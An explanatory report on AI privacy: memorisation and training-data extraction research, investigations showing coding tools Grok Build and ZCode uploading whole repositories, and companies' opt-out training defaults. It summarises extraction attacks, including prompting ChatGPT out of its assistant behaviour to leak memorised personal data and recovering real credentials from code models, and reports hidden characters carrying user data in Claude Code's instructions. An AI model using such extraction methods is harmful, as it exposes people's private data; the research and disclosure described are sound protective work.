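The causes of memorisation are hard to study in ordinary models, because a passage that appears often may also be easy to predict. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in the Hubble suite by deciding at random which texts to insert into the corpus and how often. The texts included invented biographies, with birthdays and email addresses, and chats under randomly assigned usernames. They inserted some texts up to 256 times and left others out for comparison. They trained models with one or eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

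Memorisation also depended on the size of the model and on when the texts appeared in training, not only on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. At the same number of copies, the eight-billion-parameter models memorised more than the smaller ones. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. It memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

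Removing exact duplicates, a common precaution, may not be enough. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies, and the personal details could still be recovered. With many repetitions, the larger of these models was even better at supplying details from a name alone. The same could happen to a person described in different words on many websites.

The largest Hubble corpus was at most about a twentieth the size of GPT-6 Astra's, so the number of copies that led Hubble models to memorise a text can't be applied directly to GPT-6 Astra. Each text makes up a smaller share of a commercial corpus, which makes memorisation less likely, but a bigger model memorises more readily.

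Fine-tuning has its own memorisation risks because it comes late in training and often uses small datasets. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorised more when the dataset was small, when each training step changed the parameters more, and when training went on too long. Stopping when the model did best on held-out examples prevented much of the memorisation, which otherwise kept rising until training had run about ten times as long. Stopping early helped least with rare details that the model couldn't predict from the rest of the record, typically including phone numbers and patient identifiers.

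Model size had no consistent effect in these experiments when training stopped early. This doesn't contradict the Hubble result, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, most of which had a billion parameters or fewer.

Repetition during fine-tuning matters less if the model can copy the secret from its input. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails that contained four-digit codes. When the code was visible in the original email, the model learned to copy it and could hardly recall it later, even after many repetitions. When the researchers blanked out the code in the original but left it in the example answer, the model had to memorise it, and later recall could become reliable.

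This could happen by accident with logs from a coding assistant. If a filter removed a password from the user's prompt but missed it in the reply, any developer who trained on the replies would be using the more dangerous kind of example.

### Personal data

Early extraction studies mainly established that models do memorise training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed them by searching the web by hand. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues automated the checking with nine terabytes of web text. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, seemed to have memorised almost nothing until the researchers found a way to make it abandon its usual chatbot behaviour. For $200, they then extracted more than 10,000 passages, including personal details of dozens of people. This showed that training a model to behave as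 an assistant can hide memorised text without removing it. The method didn't work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

The more recent Hubble experiments tested how much an attacker needs to know beforehand. An attacker who already had most of a person's biography could recover the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy from the larger model trained on the smaller corpus, when the training data contained 16 copies of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only the name. The chats were harder to exploit. Given a username, the models did little better than chance at picking that user's persona (a short description of their interests and life) from ten options. When picking the username from the persona, their best accuracy was 34%, with 64 copies in the training data, compared with 10% for guessing.

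Personal details are easier to extract for famous people. When Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 about public figures, it gave consistent, though not necessarily correct, email addresses 58% of the time and home addresses 54% of the time. Hubble's findings on repetition give reason not to assume similar rates for a private person whose address appears once in the training data.

All of these experiments tried to extract training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) examined what models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. The study tested three open models and searched the full training corpora for every output, counting matches of at least 50 tokens. The ranges below cover four combinations of model and corpus.

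| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence that was not in the corpus | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence on a subject close to the corpus | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Most of the long unprompted matches in the last row were software licenses, code, page templates and other text that appears in many places. But 6.6% of the unprompted outputs from one model, Comma, reproduced long passages that occurred only once in its corpus.

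The low rates for ordinary sentences are partly reassuring. The models tested were "base" models, which have not been trained as assistants, and the sentences were not a sample of real requests. A question about a named person or document gives a model a much stronger cue than an everyday sentence does.

### Credentials and code

For credentials, the important numbers are how many strings a model produced, how many of them were real and how many still worked. Reports often give only the first. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that obtained 2,702 credentials from GitHub Copilot and 129 from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. These figures count what the tools generated, and a model can easily generate a fake string in the right format, so they don't show how many real secrets the tools had memorised.

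Nie and colleagues did check, using public code files that contained six common types of credential. They set aside 1,200 files for the test, 200 for each type, removed the credentials and had five open code models fill the gaps. Their method obtained 1,076 real credentials in total, while two earlier methods obtained 230 and 845.

"Real" means either that the online service accepted the credential or that the researchers found it in GitHub's code search, so the 1,076 is not a count of working keys. Several of the types are also less sensitive than "secret" suggests. One is a Stripe key for testing payments, and three are account identifiers that aren't meant to give access on their own. The result is still strong evidence of memorisation, because a model would not produce so many existing strings by chance. The strings all came from code that was already public.

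The same researchers compared 311 real credentials with 311 invented ones from a single model. After the first few tokens of a real credential, the model usually gave each next token a probability close to 1. With invented ones, its probabilities were much more scattered. This is what one would expect if the model had memorised the real credentials and was generating the others from scratch.

There is less evidence about commercial systems. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports credentials extracted from three deployed systems, but its controlled tests used keys that the researchers had planted through fine-tuning.

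Models can also reproduce code that contains no credentials. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 of the longest matches that OLMo 3 had produced without a prompt, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. But memorisation of code is easy to overstate because code is repetitive. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, found that code models correctly predicted between 41% and 54% of the next tokens in files outside their training data. The researchers treated only higher scores as signs of memorisation, and assembled 50,000 memorised samples containing sensitive data to test ways of removing such data from models.

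The comparison was not ideal because, for two of the three model families, the unseen files were in programming languages the models hadn't trained on. The models would probably have done better on unseen code in a familiar language, so the threshold may have been too low, and some of the flagged samples may have been predictable rather than memorised.

### Membership inference

Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on their file usually can't get the model to reproduce it. They may instead try membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behavior whether a particular record was in its training set. The usual sign is that the model gives the record a higher probability than expected, since training raises the probability of the text in the training set.

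It is hard to know what probability a model would give a record it has not seen. A standard contract gets a high probability whether or not the model has seen that copy. A test that compares a model's older training documents with newer documents it has not seen may only be detecting changes in subject and vocabulary. If the record has near-copies elsewhere, such as forks of a repository, a correct positive result may mean that the company used one of those.

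Membership tests, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, often give only a weak signal. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) tested small models fine-tuned to classify medical sentences in four languages. Their membership test was right 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Suppose a test recognizes 59% of the files a company used and wrongly flags 41% of the files it didn't use. If one in ten of the suspected files was in the training set, being flagged raises the chance that a file was used from 10% to only about 14%.

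Membership inference works better on some records than others. Wei and colleagues found that it became easier with more copies of a record. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mention an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall, although membership was almost perfectly detectable for some patients. A poor average score therefore doesn't mean that everyone is safe, and the owner of a single file usually can't tell whether it is one of the exceptions.

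### Why planted canaries are stronger

A canary provides a known baseline because the person who plants it chooses the secret at random. Suppose she picks one of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes and puts it in a document. She can later rank all the codes by the probability a model gives them in that context. If the model never trained on the document, her code has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking first.

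Researchers express this ranking as *exposure*. If there are *N* possible secrets and the true one has rank *r*, the exposure is log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*. For a four-digit code, rank 1 gives about 13.3 bits, rank 100 gives 6.6 and rank 5,000 gives 1. Each extra bit halves the probability that the code would rank that high by chance. Exposure can reveal that training on the code affected the model, even if the model never outputs it.

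Outsiders can rarely calculate it for a commercial chatbot, because they would need the probabilities of all the alternatives. They have to wait for the canary to appear in the output, so the canary must be long enough to rule out a chance match.

Whether a canary leaves a trace depends partly on what else is in the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canary codes planted twice left a detectable trace when other codes in the same training set appeared more often, but not when every code appeared only twice. A few copies late in training could also leave a stronger trace than many early ones. A filter might delete a canary before training because it looks like a password.

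Even a successful canary shows only that the marked document, or a copy of it, reached the training set. To find out how it got there, the owner would need to plant a different canary in each place, such as the private repository, a file that only the coding agent opens, and the public website.

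## Sending, storing and training: what coding tools do with a user's files

A planted marker can reveal where data goes even if no model trains on it. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), the independent researcher cereblab describes putting unique markers in test projects, opening the projects in xAI's coding agent Grok Build, and recording what the program sent out. Grok Build sent whole projects to xAI, including files the agent had not opened. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop this, because the setting applied to training rather than uploads.

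### Three permissions

Someone who uses a cloud coding agent may give the company separate permissions to receive their files, to keep copies after answering the request, and to train models on them. A company can process a file and discard it at once, or keep it for a month to investigate abuse and never train on it. It can't store or train on a file that it never received, so a user who blocks sending also blocks storage and training. But a user who refuses training may still be sending everything.

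Business customers can sometimes get zero data retention, a contractual setting under which the provider still receives their files but doesn't keep inputs and outputs after serving the request. The terms can change with a new product. Axios reports that when Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping user data from those models for 30 days for safety work, although several enterprise customers had zero-data-retention agreements.

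### What an agent has to send

A coding agent has to send some code because the model runs on the company's servers. To fix a faulty function, the model needs the function's code, the error message and probably some of the code that calls the function. The agent reads these on the user's machine and sends them as part of the context, which is the text the model can use when it answers. A user who doesn't want to send anything needs a model that runs on their own hardware.

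In a large project, the agent also has to find the right files. It can search for names and phrases on the user's machine or use an index. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely describes how the code editor Cursor builds its index. Cursor converts the code into embeddings on the user's machine. These are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each piece of code. Cursor then sends the embeddings to its server, which doesn't store the code itself.

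An agent can work on a repository without giving the company a full copy, and it rarely needs the whole git history. If a task depends on why someone changed a line two years ago, the agent can look up that commit locally and send only the relevant part. Some products, such as code hosting services, do need a complete copy, but their users generally know they are handing one over.

### How cereblab tested Grok Build

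Programs normally encrypt what they send, so anyone watching the network sees the destination and the amount of data but not the contents. To read the contents, cereblab used an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. The researcher set the test computer to trust the proxy's security certificate. Grok Build then accepted the proxy as if it were xAI's server, and the proxy decrypted each request, recorded it and passed it on. This wouldn't have worked if Grok Build had accepted only xAI's own certificate, as some applications do with their makers' certificates.

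One test project contained a .env file with an invented API key and database password. When Grok Build read the file, it sent both values unaltered in its request to the model. It also uploaded them separately for storage, in an archive of the session. An agent has to send the model the files it reads, but Grok Build could have blanked out the password first, and it didn't need to store a copy. The invented values didn't look much like real keys, so the test can't rule out a filter that recognizes common key formats.

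Another test ran Grok Build on a repository of about 12 GB, filled with random data so that compression couldn't shrink it. The tool's requests to the model totaled 192 KB. In the same session, the tool sent 5.10 GiB to a storage address, mostly in pieces of about 75 MB, and the server accepted every piece. The recording stopped before the upload finished. Since 192 KB can't hold 5 GiB of random data, the model couldn't have received most of those files.

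The researcher puts the ratio between the two amounts at about 27,800, while Axios gives 26,000. The difference probably comes from units, since 5.10 GiB is about 5.48 billion bytes and reading it as 5.1 billion gives roughly the lower ratio.

Because the volume alone doesn't show which files were in the upload, cereblab put a marker in one file of a real project and told the agent to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build uploaded a 152 KB git bundle, a single file containing a repository and its history. The researcher unpacked the recorded bundle and recovered 47 files, all four commits and the marker from the unread file. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

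"Improve the model" was off during the first of these bundle tests. The server's reply to the program still listed uploads as enabled.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the recording doesn't show the model disobeying an instruction not to read the files, although many people retold the story that way. In a control test, the marker from an unread file never appeared in the requests to the model. The upload went through a separate channel, so an instruction to the model could not have prevented it. A user who writes "don't look at the secrets folder" may therefore not stop the tool from uploading that folder.

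### What the tests did not prove

The most important gap the report lists is that cereblab did not prove that xAI had trained on any of the code. The tests also didn't establish that a full 12 GB upload would finish, or whether Grok Build uploads files that Git is set to ignore. Recordings of some smaller uploads were lost. The researcher had looked for a description of the uploads only in the installation and quick-start instructions, and hadn't tried every setting.

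An earlier draft concluded that the large uploads had failed, because a monitor following one running process counted less than 1 MB of outgoing data. The monitor missed the uploads because a separate process was sending them. The researcher withdrew the claim after recording the traffic properly.

A user called wetlink, commenting under the report, found signs of the same behavior on another machine with an identical copy of the program. Grok Build's log there had 339 entries for queued uploads from four repositories. In one session, the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes another user who saw the tool upload SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), a password manager's database and personal files such as family photos and videos. These are users' own accounts, and the queued uploads may not have reached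 the server, but they suggest that the problem extended well beyond code.

### xAI's response

On July 13 the uploads stopped without an update to the program. The Hacker News reports that cereblab repeated the test six times with the same version and saw no storage uploads. The server was now sending an instruction to disable them. Another developer received the same instruction, so it wasn't limited to one account. The server-side change protected users quickly, but xAI could also turn the uploads back on remotely. An analysis of a later version, 0.2.99, found that the upload code was still there.

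The company said that it had never stored code from business teams with zero data retention, and that other users could use the /privacy command to disable retention and delete data already uploaded. Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. cereblab checked the /privacy command and found that it controlled what the company kept but did not limit what the program sent.

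xAI also said that it had turned retention off by default for all Grok Build users from July 12. Within days it published the program's source code under an open license, along with a statement quoted by Willison: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." The recordings seem to contradict this, but both could be correct. wetlink had found a setting called disable_codebase_upload, which a user could add to a configuration file on their own machine. It blocked repository uploads even when wetlink tried to force them on. If the company meant this setting, its statement fits the evidence. It can't be true of "Improve the model" if users were supposed to understand that switch as a way of disabling uploads.

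The distinction is a weak defense, since people had to know about the uploads before they would look for a way to stop them. Even wetlink, who was testing the settings carefully, at first reported that two other settings had no effect. Those two did work, but leftover settings elsewhere on the computer had overridden them.

Musk said that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely rejects this explanation, arguing that neither old commits nor .env files are useful for debugging. That goes a little too far, because a copy of a project before and after each request could help an engineer reproduce a fault, and a fault may well depend on a settings file. It is much harder to explain why debugging required the full history, or why the program didn't ask first. As of July, the company had not explained why it uploaded full repositories by default or said how many users this affected.

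The published code resolved only some of these questions. Willison found remnants of the upload system, including a function that now just returns an error. But the company had released the code as a single commit, so outsiders couldn't see when the uploads began or what the developers had written about them.

### ZCode and the 313 MB archive

Two months later, a developer who writes as ferstar was freeing up disk space when he noticed a large folder belonging to ZCode, a coding agent from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). In *Inside ZCode*, ferstar (2026) reports that the folder contained a 313 MB encrypted archive of a commercial project he was working on. A file next to the archive recorded 564 failed attempts to upload it.

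He couldn't open the archive because ZCode had encrypted its contents with a one-time key, then encrypted that key with a public key from Z.ai's server. Decrypting the one-time key requires the matching private key, which Z.ai kept. This protects the archive from anyone who intercepts it on the way to the server, but Z.ai can still open it.

ZCode had left an unencrypted list of the archive's 42,411 files. By size, 86.6% of the material came from the .git folder, where Git keeps a project's history. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) divides this into a cache of large files that Git manages separately (56.8%) and the store of commits and old file versions (29.6%), so the news reports that describe all of it as history need some qualification. Current source code and documents made up about 13.4%.

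The smaller share is still the more sensitive, because it can contain passwords that developers deleted long ago. ZCode had filters to leave out key files and anything over 1 MB. But 林 and 郑 report in *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪* that ZCode applied its rules in order and approved the .git folder before it reached those filters, so they had no effect on the Git history.

Accounts conflict on whether the big archive, the best-known one, ever left the machine. The summary attached to Stan (2026), *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, states that ZCode uploaded it, while the article itself describes it as waiting to be uploaded. 虎嗅网's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026), an account on the Chinese business site Huxiu, confirms that the upload never succeeded. But when ferstar then tried a small public repository, the server accepted a snapshot of its 538 files, compressed to about 15 KB, so ZCode could upload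 a whole workspace.

Another developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated the investigation on his own computer. 林 and 郑 report that he confirmed that the server accepted at least one upload, while Stan says he saw at least three. Either number supports the main finding.

### Which switch did what

According to ferstar's analysis of the code, as reported by 林 and 郑, ZCode kept packing and uploading repository snapshots while the user was logged in, even with two seemingly relevant settings turned off. "Optimize experience" controlled whether Z.ai could use data for training, and "Repository snapshot index" controlled whether the server indexed a snapshot after receiving it. When ferstar deleted an archive waiting to be uploaded, the program made a new one within half an hour.

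| Setting | What it controlled | Effect on repository uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Build: "Improve the model" | Training | None |
| Grok Build: /privacy | Storage | None |
| Grok Build: disable_codebase_upload | Sending the repository | Blocked them in wetlink's test |
| ZCode: "Optimize experience" | Training | None |
| ZCode: "Repository snapshot index" | Indexing on the server | None |

Neither company gave users an obvious setting to control whether their code was sent. A user who turned off every visible option could reasonably have believed that their code stayed on their machine.

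### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologized on September 18, the day ferstar published. It blamed a code-indexing feature that supported restoring earlier versions and "Repo Wiki", which writes project documentation. The company said that generating a wiki page could trigger an upload, but that it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready. The feature had been on by default after launch, and Z.ai said it had fixed the problem.

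Z.ai's servers have to be able to read code to write a wiki about it, which would explain why the private key is there. If a cloud feature needed the code, ferstar was wrong to conclude that the key arrangement could only exist to let Z.ai read users' code whenever it wanted.

The explanation fits the rest of the evidence less well. ZCode took snapshots before each prompt as well as after tasks, up to 62 times in one session, and a user who asks a question isn't requesting a wiki page. 林 and 郑 also note that, according to Z.ai's current documentation, the wiki doesn't read git history, so the feature apparently never needed most of what ZCode packed. They report that developers had noticed a line in the release notes for September 16, two days before the apology, about reducing the memory used by "repository snapshot uploads". Z.ai later deleted the line, which suggests that its engineers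 already knew about the uploads.

Some business users say they were seriously affected. 虎嗅网's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026) describes a letter in which Taiyuan Chengming Technology accused ZCode of uploading source code, database passwords and employees' personal information. The firm questioned whether Z.ai had fixed the problem, because it had detected uploads in the early hours of the day Z.ai apologized. But the apology came that evening, so Z.ai could have made the fix in between. Outsiders haven't confirmed how much of the firm's data Z.ai received.

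Version 3.14.0 removed both the wiki and the code that created and uploaded snapshots. Z.ai also published ZCode's source, and *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that ferstar checked it and confirmed the upload code was gone. The public repository had only two commits, so, like xAI's, it didn't help reconstruct what earlier versions did. *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap* (Li, 2026) reports that Z.ai also began preparing a zero-data-retention option for its model platform. That option would address storage but wouldn't change what ZCode sends.

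Two outside organizations examined the cloud storage and reported that the data was gone, though examining empty storage can't show what it held before. Z.ai says it never trained on the uploads. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) noted that, as of September 24, the full audit reports were unpublished and Z.ai had not disclosed whether anyone had opened or decrypted the files.

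### Would the companies have wanted the data for training?

Git history would be useful training material because, as 林 and 郑 explain, it records the code before and after each change and often the reason for the change. ZCode's snapshots could have added what the user asked for and whether they later undid the agent's work, which is the kind of labeled example that companies normally pay people to produce. Private projects would also make good tests because no model has been trained on them.

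But a company that set out to collect training data would probably have been more selective. It would want the prompts and code changes, and would have little reason to pay to store hundreds of megabytes of cached large files. 林 and 郑 think an aggressive product decision combined with careless engineering fits the evidence better. That seems the more likely explanation for ZCode, although it doesn't show what Z.ai might have done with the data after collecting it. A badly designed feature can still produce a useful dataset, but neither case provides direct evidence of training.

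### Do other coding agents do this?

In cereblab's comparison, reported by The Hacker News, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but a usage limit interrupted its test on a realistic task. All of these agents still send the files they open.

In October, The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run largely by AI, tried a similar test. It ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI three times each on a project with markers planted in four places. It found no markers or git bundles in any of the nine recordings. Codex sent the only large upload outside the model requests, about 400 KB of usage statistics with no file contents.

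These results are good evidence that the three tools don't upload the whole repository in every session, but weaker evidence against occasional uploads. If a tool uploaded a repository in one session out of ten, three independent runs would miss it 73% of the time. The October test also used only one prompt, one computer and default settings.

A search for markers could miss ZCode's uploads, because ZCode encrypted its archives before sending them. A large encrypted upload would stand out, but the 15 KB snapshot of ferstar's public repository was smaller than the 48 KB request in which Grok Build had sent the invented password. To detect an upload that small, a tester would have to account for every unexplained request.

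Gergely writes that the main competitors have never violated users' trust in this way. The tests support a narrower claim, about repository uploads in particular versions, and they covered only file contents. 林 and 郑 describe how Claude Code checked a user's proxy settings and whether the computer was in a Chinese time zone, then passed the result to Anthropic through hidden characters in the instructions to the model. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that this was an experiment to detect account abuse and the copying of the company's models. The experiment sent far less data than a repository upload would, and a test with planted file markers would not have found it.

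### Cursor Origin

Some services store whole repositories because customers use them to host code. In August 2026, Cursor, which belongs to SpaceX, launched Origin, a platform for hosting and reviewing code. Customers can create repositories there or connect existing ones from GitHub. For a connected project, changes still go to GitHub, which holds the authoritative version.

Cursor turned Origin on by default for paid plans. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) found that Cursor had published no data terms for the service as of August 18. Customers still had to choose which GitHub repositories to connect, so the default didn't give Cursor a copy of everyone's code. But a customer could start using the service without finding out whether Cursor might train on the connected repositories or how long it would keep them after disconnection.

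A traffic recording would be little help here because it would show code going to a hosting service, which is expected. Customers want to know how else the stored copy is used, and they can learn that only from terms or internal records. GitHub has at least published a statement about private code "at rest". Without terms for Origin, customers had no published promise to hold Cursor to, though the missing terms aren't evidence that the company was training on Origin repositories.

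### What a traffic recording can establish

An outsider with a working proxy and a planted marker can show that a particular file left a computer, where it went and whether the server accepted it. The Grok Build evidence is strong because other people can repeat the test and because the uploaded bundle contained the exact marker. For ZCode, a proxy would have recorded only an encrypted archive, so ferstar relied on the file list stored on his disk and on reverse-engineering the program.

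A server's acceptance of files doesn't quite prove that they were stored long term. For Grok Build, the company's promise to delete the data supplied the missing evidence, and the program contained the name of a Google Cloud storage location. A recording can't show who later opened the files, copied them elsewhere or trained on them.

A recording also applies only to the version, account and settings tested. xAI changed Grok Build's behavior from its servers overnight, so a clean result may not hold the next day. Users who want to know what a tool sent before they started recording have to rely on any logs it left, as both Grok Build and ZCode did.

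林 and 郑 suggest that companies should publish the addresses their agents contact and the kinds of data they send, and that each agent should keep a readable log of every transfer on the user's machine. Ordinary users could then notice a 5 GiB upload without setting up a proxy. Because the company's own program would write the log, someone would still have to record the traffic occasionally to check that the log matches it.

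## Consent by default: what AI companies ask of their users

Grok Build users who turned off "Improve the model" knew the setting existed, but many people never open an AI tool's settings page. Companies that train on users' data by default treat this inaction as permission. They usually say this gives users a choice, while critics say most users never chose anything. Which description is fairer depends on what counts as consent.

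### What consent requires

Most accounts of consent share a few conditions. People must know what they are agreeing to and have a real choice, which they don't have if refusing would mean losing something they depend on. They have to give some sign that they agree. They also need the authority to agree, so a tenant can't consent to the sale of the landlord's house. If the arrangement continues, they should normally be able to withdraw.

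*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of "consent". In the first, someone who understands a proposal, and isn't under another person's control, deliberately authorizes it. In the second, someone only satisfies an institution's rules, for example by signing a hospital form without reading it. A user who has never heard of a training setting can consent to it only in the second sense.

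An opt-out scheme treats silence as agreement, which can be reasonable. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that he is moving a meeting and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, they have all agreed. Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only if people know they are being asked, have a reasonable time to object, can object easily and won't suffer badly for it.

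If a company shows every user a plain question with a deadline, silence can be some evidence of agreement. If it changes a setting without telling anyone, silence is no evidence, because users who approve and users who haven't heard of the change both do nothing. In July 2024 the social network X turned on a setting that let it train its chatbot, Grok, on all users' posts and their conversations with Grok. MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024) reported that X hadn't notified its customers, although they could turn the setting off on the website.

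### Anthropic's pop-up

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, from August 2025, covered people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they used the coding agent Claude Code through those accounts. It did not cover business, government or education plans, or the API, through which other companies' programs use the model. A pop-up asked existing users to accept the terms and choose a training setting by October 8, 2025. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

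Users couldn't continue without seeing the pop-up, so it gave much better notice than a new paragraph in a privacy policy. But it was still a move to opt-out, as Open Terms Archive noted. Anthropic didn't mention the switch's starting position in the text of its announcement. TechCrunch described a prominent black "Accept" button with a much smaller switch below it, already set to "On", so anyone who clicked the button without changing the switch also agreed to training.

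The same switch controls how long Anthropic keeps the data. If a user allows training, the company keeps new chats and coding sessions for five years. If not, it keeps them for 30 days, as before. Anthropic says longer retention supports model development and safety work. Users can't allow training and keep the 30-day limit. Someone might want that option if they are happy for a model to learn from a conversation next month but don't want the company to still have the text in 2030, when a data breach or a court order could expose it.

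The new terms apply to "new or resumed" chats, so a user who reopens an old conversation brings it under them, perhaps without realizing it. Users can change the setting later, and Anthropic says it won't use deleted conversations in future training. Open Terms Archive notes that, even after a user refuses, the company may process content that it has flagged for safety review or that the user has reported as feedback.

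### GitHub's reversal

Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Copilot policies, features, and extensions for individuals* told users that, by default, GitHub, its affiliates and third parties wouldn't use their prompts, suggestions or code snippets for AI training. GitHub reversed that default on April 24, 2026, when it began using this data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts unless the user opted out. By November, Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* listed another individual plan, Max, under the new default.

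The data includes much more than the questions people type. GitHub lists the code around the user's cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the structure of the repository and the way the user moves around it. It also records which suggestions the user accepted or modified. A folder name can reveal an unannounced product even if nobody sees the files inside.

Copilot Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, as are enterprise-owned repositories. According to heise's *Only with opt-out*, students and teachers who get the Pro plan for free are also exempt. GitHub also preserved the choice of anyone who had already opted out through an older product-improvement setting.

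The wording matters most for private repositories. GitHub's promise not to train on them covers only code "at rest", a phrase it says it chose deliberately because Copilot processes private code while someone is using it. GitHub says Copilot can't work without this data, and in the same sentence reserves the right to train on it if the user hasn't opted out. Copilot has to process a function to fix it, but GitHub doesn't have to train on the function afterwards. Over a few months, a programmer who uses Copilot every day could expose a large part of a private repository this way, though only in pieces.

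Under the new terms, anyone who doesn't opt out grants GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a license to train on their inputs and outputs. Users still own their code, and an opt-out also applies to the affiliates. GitHub says it won't give the data to outside AI developers for their own training.

Users complained that the switch covers the whole account. A freelance programmer might gladly share a hobby project but have no right to share a client's, and she has to use one setting for both. According to heise, others asked for at least a discount if their data was going to improve a product GitHub sells.

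### Defaults at other companies

Most large developers now train on consumers' conversations unless those consumers opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* tells people on personal plans that data sharing is "enabled for you by default". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

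Google turns on its Keep Activity setting by default for adults and uses the saved activity to train its models, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. It promises Workspace customers, mostly businesses and schools, that it won't train on their data without permission. Microsoft trains on conversations with its consumer chatbot, with some exceptions. xAI (2025) offers Grok users a switch for training. The company's *Enterprise FAQs*, which use its newer name, SpaceXSI, rule out training on business data unless the customer agrees.

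| Company | Consumer plans | Business plans | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | Trains unless the user opts out | No training unless the organization opts in | August 2026 |
| Google (Gemini) | Trains on adults' chats unless they turn off Keep Activity; audio and live video need an opt-in | No training without permission | July 2026; business terms October 2026 |
| Microsoft (Copilot chatbot) | Trains on signed-in adults' chats unless they opt out; six countries excluded | No training on organizational accounts | May 2026 |
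| Meta (Meta AI) | Trains on conversations with the assistant; people in the EU can object | No training on data sent through the Llama API | 2025 |
| xAI (Grok) | Trains unless the user opts out | No training without agreement | May 2025; business terms undated |
| Cursor | May train if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode on by default for teams | 2025 |

The terms for Meta, Cursor and Grok's consumer plans are more than a year old, and Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, so these rows may be out of date.

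Almost every AI company gives businesses a better default than consumers. Companies could presumably run opt-in schemes for consumers too, since they already do so for business customers. The most likely explanation is bargaining power. A bank's lawyers would refuse a contract that let a supplier train on the bank's documents, and the supplier would lose a large account. SpaceXSI sometimes offers business customers free credits in exchange for permission to train on their data, which is close to what the GitHub users wanted.

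Google also asks consumers for permission before using their voice recordings. For people in Europe, it names consent as its legal basis for using those recordings but relies on "legitimate interests", a separate basis in European law, to train on ordinary chats. So Google doesn't claim that Europeans who leave the Keep Activity setting on have legally consented to training on their chats.

### The companies' argument

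GitHub argues in its announcement, as most of these companies do, that data from real use improves models, that it has told users about the change, that they can refuse, and that other companies do the same.

There is some evidence that training on user data improves AI tools. GitHub first trained on Copilot data from Microsoft employees and reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages. OpenAI makes the same general claim. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), from EFF, a US digital rights group critical of default collection, accepts that AI tools tend to become more accurate and useful as they train on more information, but holds that people should always be able to opt out.

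GitHub gives no figures. An acceptance rate measures how often programmers keep a suggestion, and they sometimes keep bad code. The employee trial also produced gains without data from the public, which is awkward for GitHub. GitHub argues that more varied data would help with more varied work, and it could add that the few people who volunteer under an opt-in scheme might not be typical. That is a reasonable concern, but the current data isn't representative either, since it leaves out business customers. Even a large improvement wouldn't show that the people who supplied the data had agreed to its use.

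Whether users really know about the change is more doubtful. GitHub and Anthropic announced their changes openly, but a user who reads that GitHub excludes private repositories "at rest" may reasonably stop reading and conclude that her private code is safe. In a 2011 paper on online privacy, Nissenbaum calls the underlying problem the transparency paradox: a notice short enough for people to read leaves out details that matter, and hardly anyone reads a notice that includes them. Google's notice is the long kind. One sentence in a list of settings explains that those settings don't control how Google turns chats into anonymized data for improving its services.

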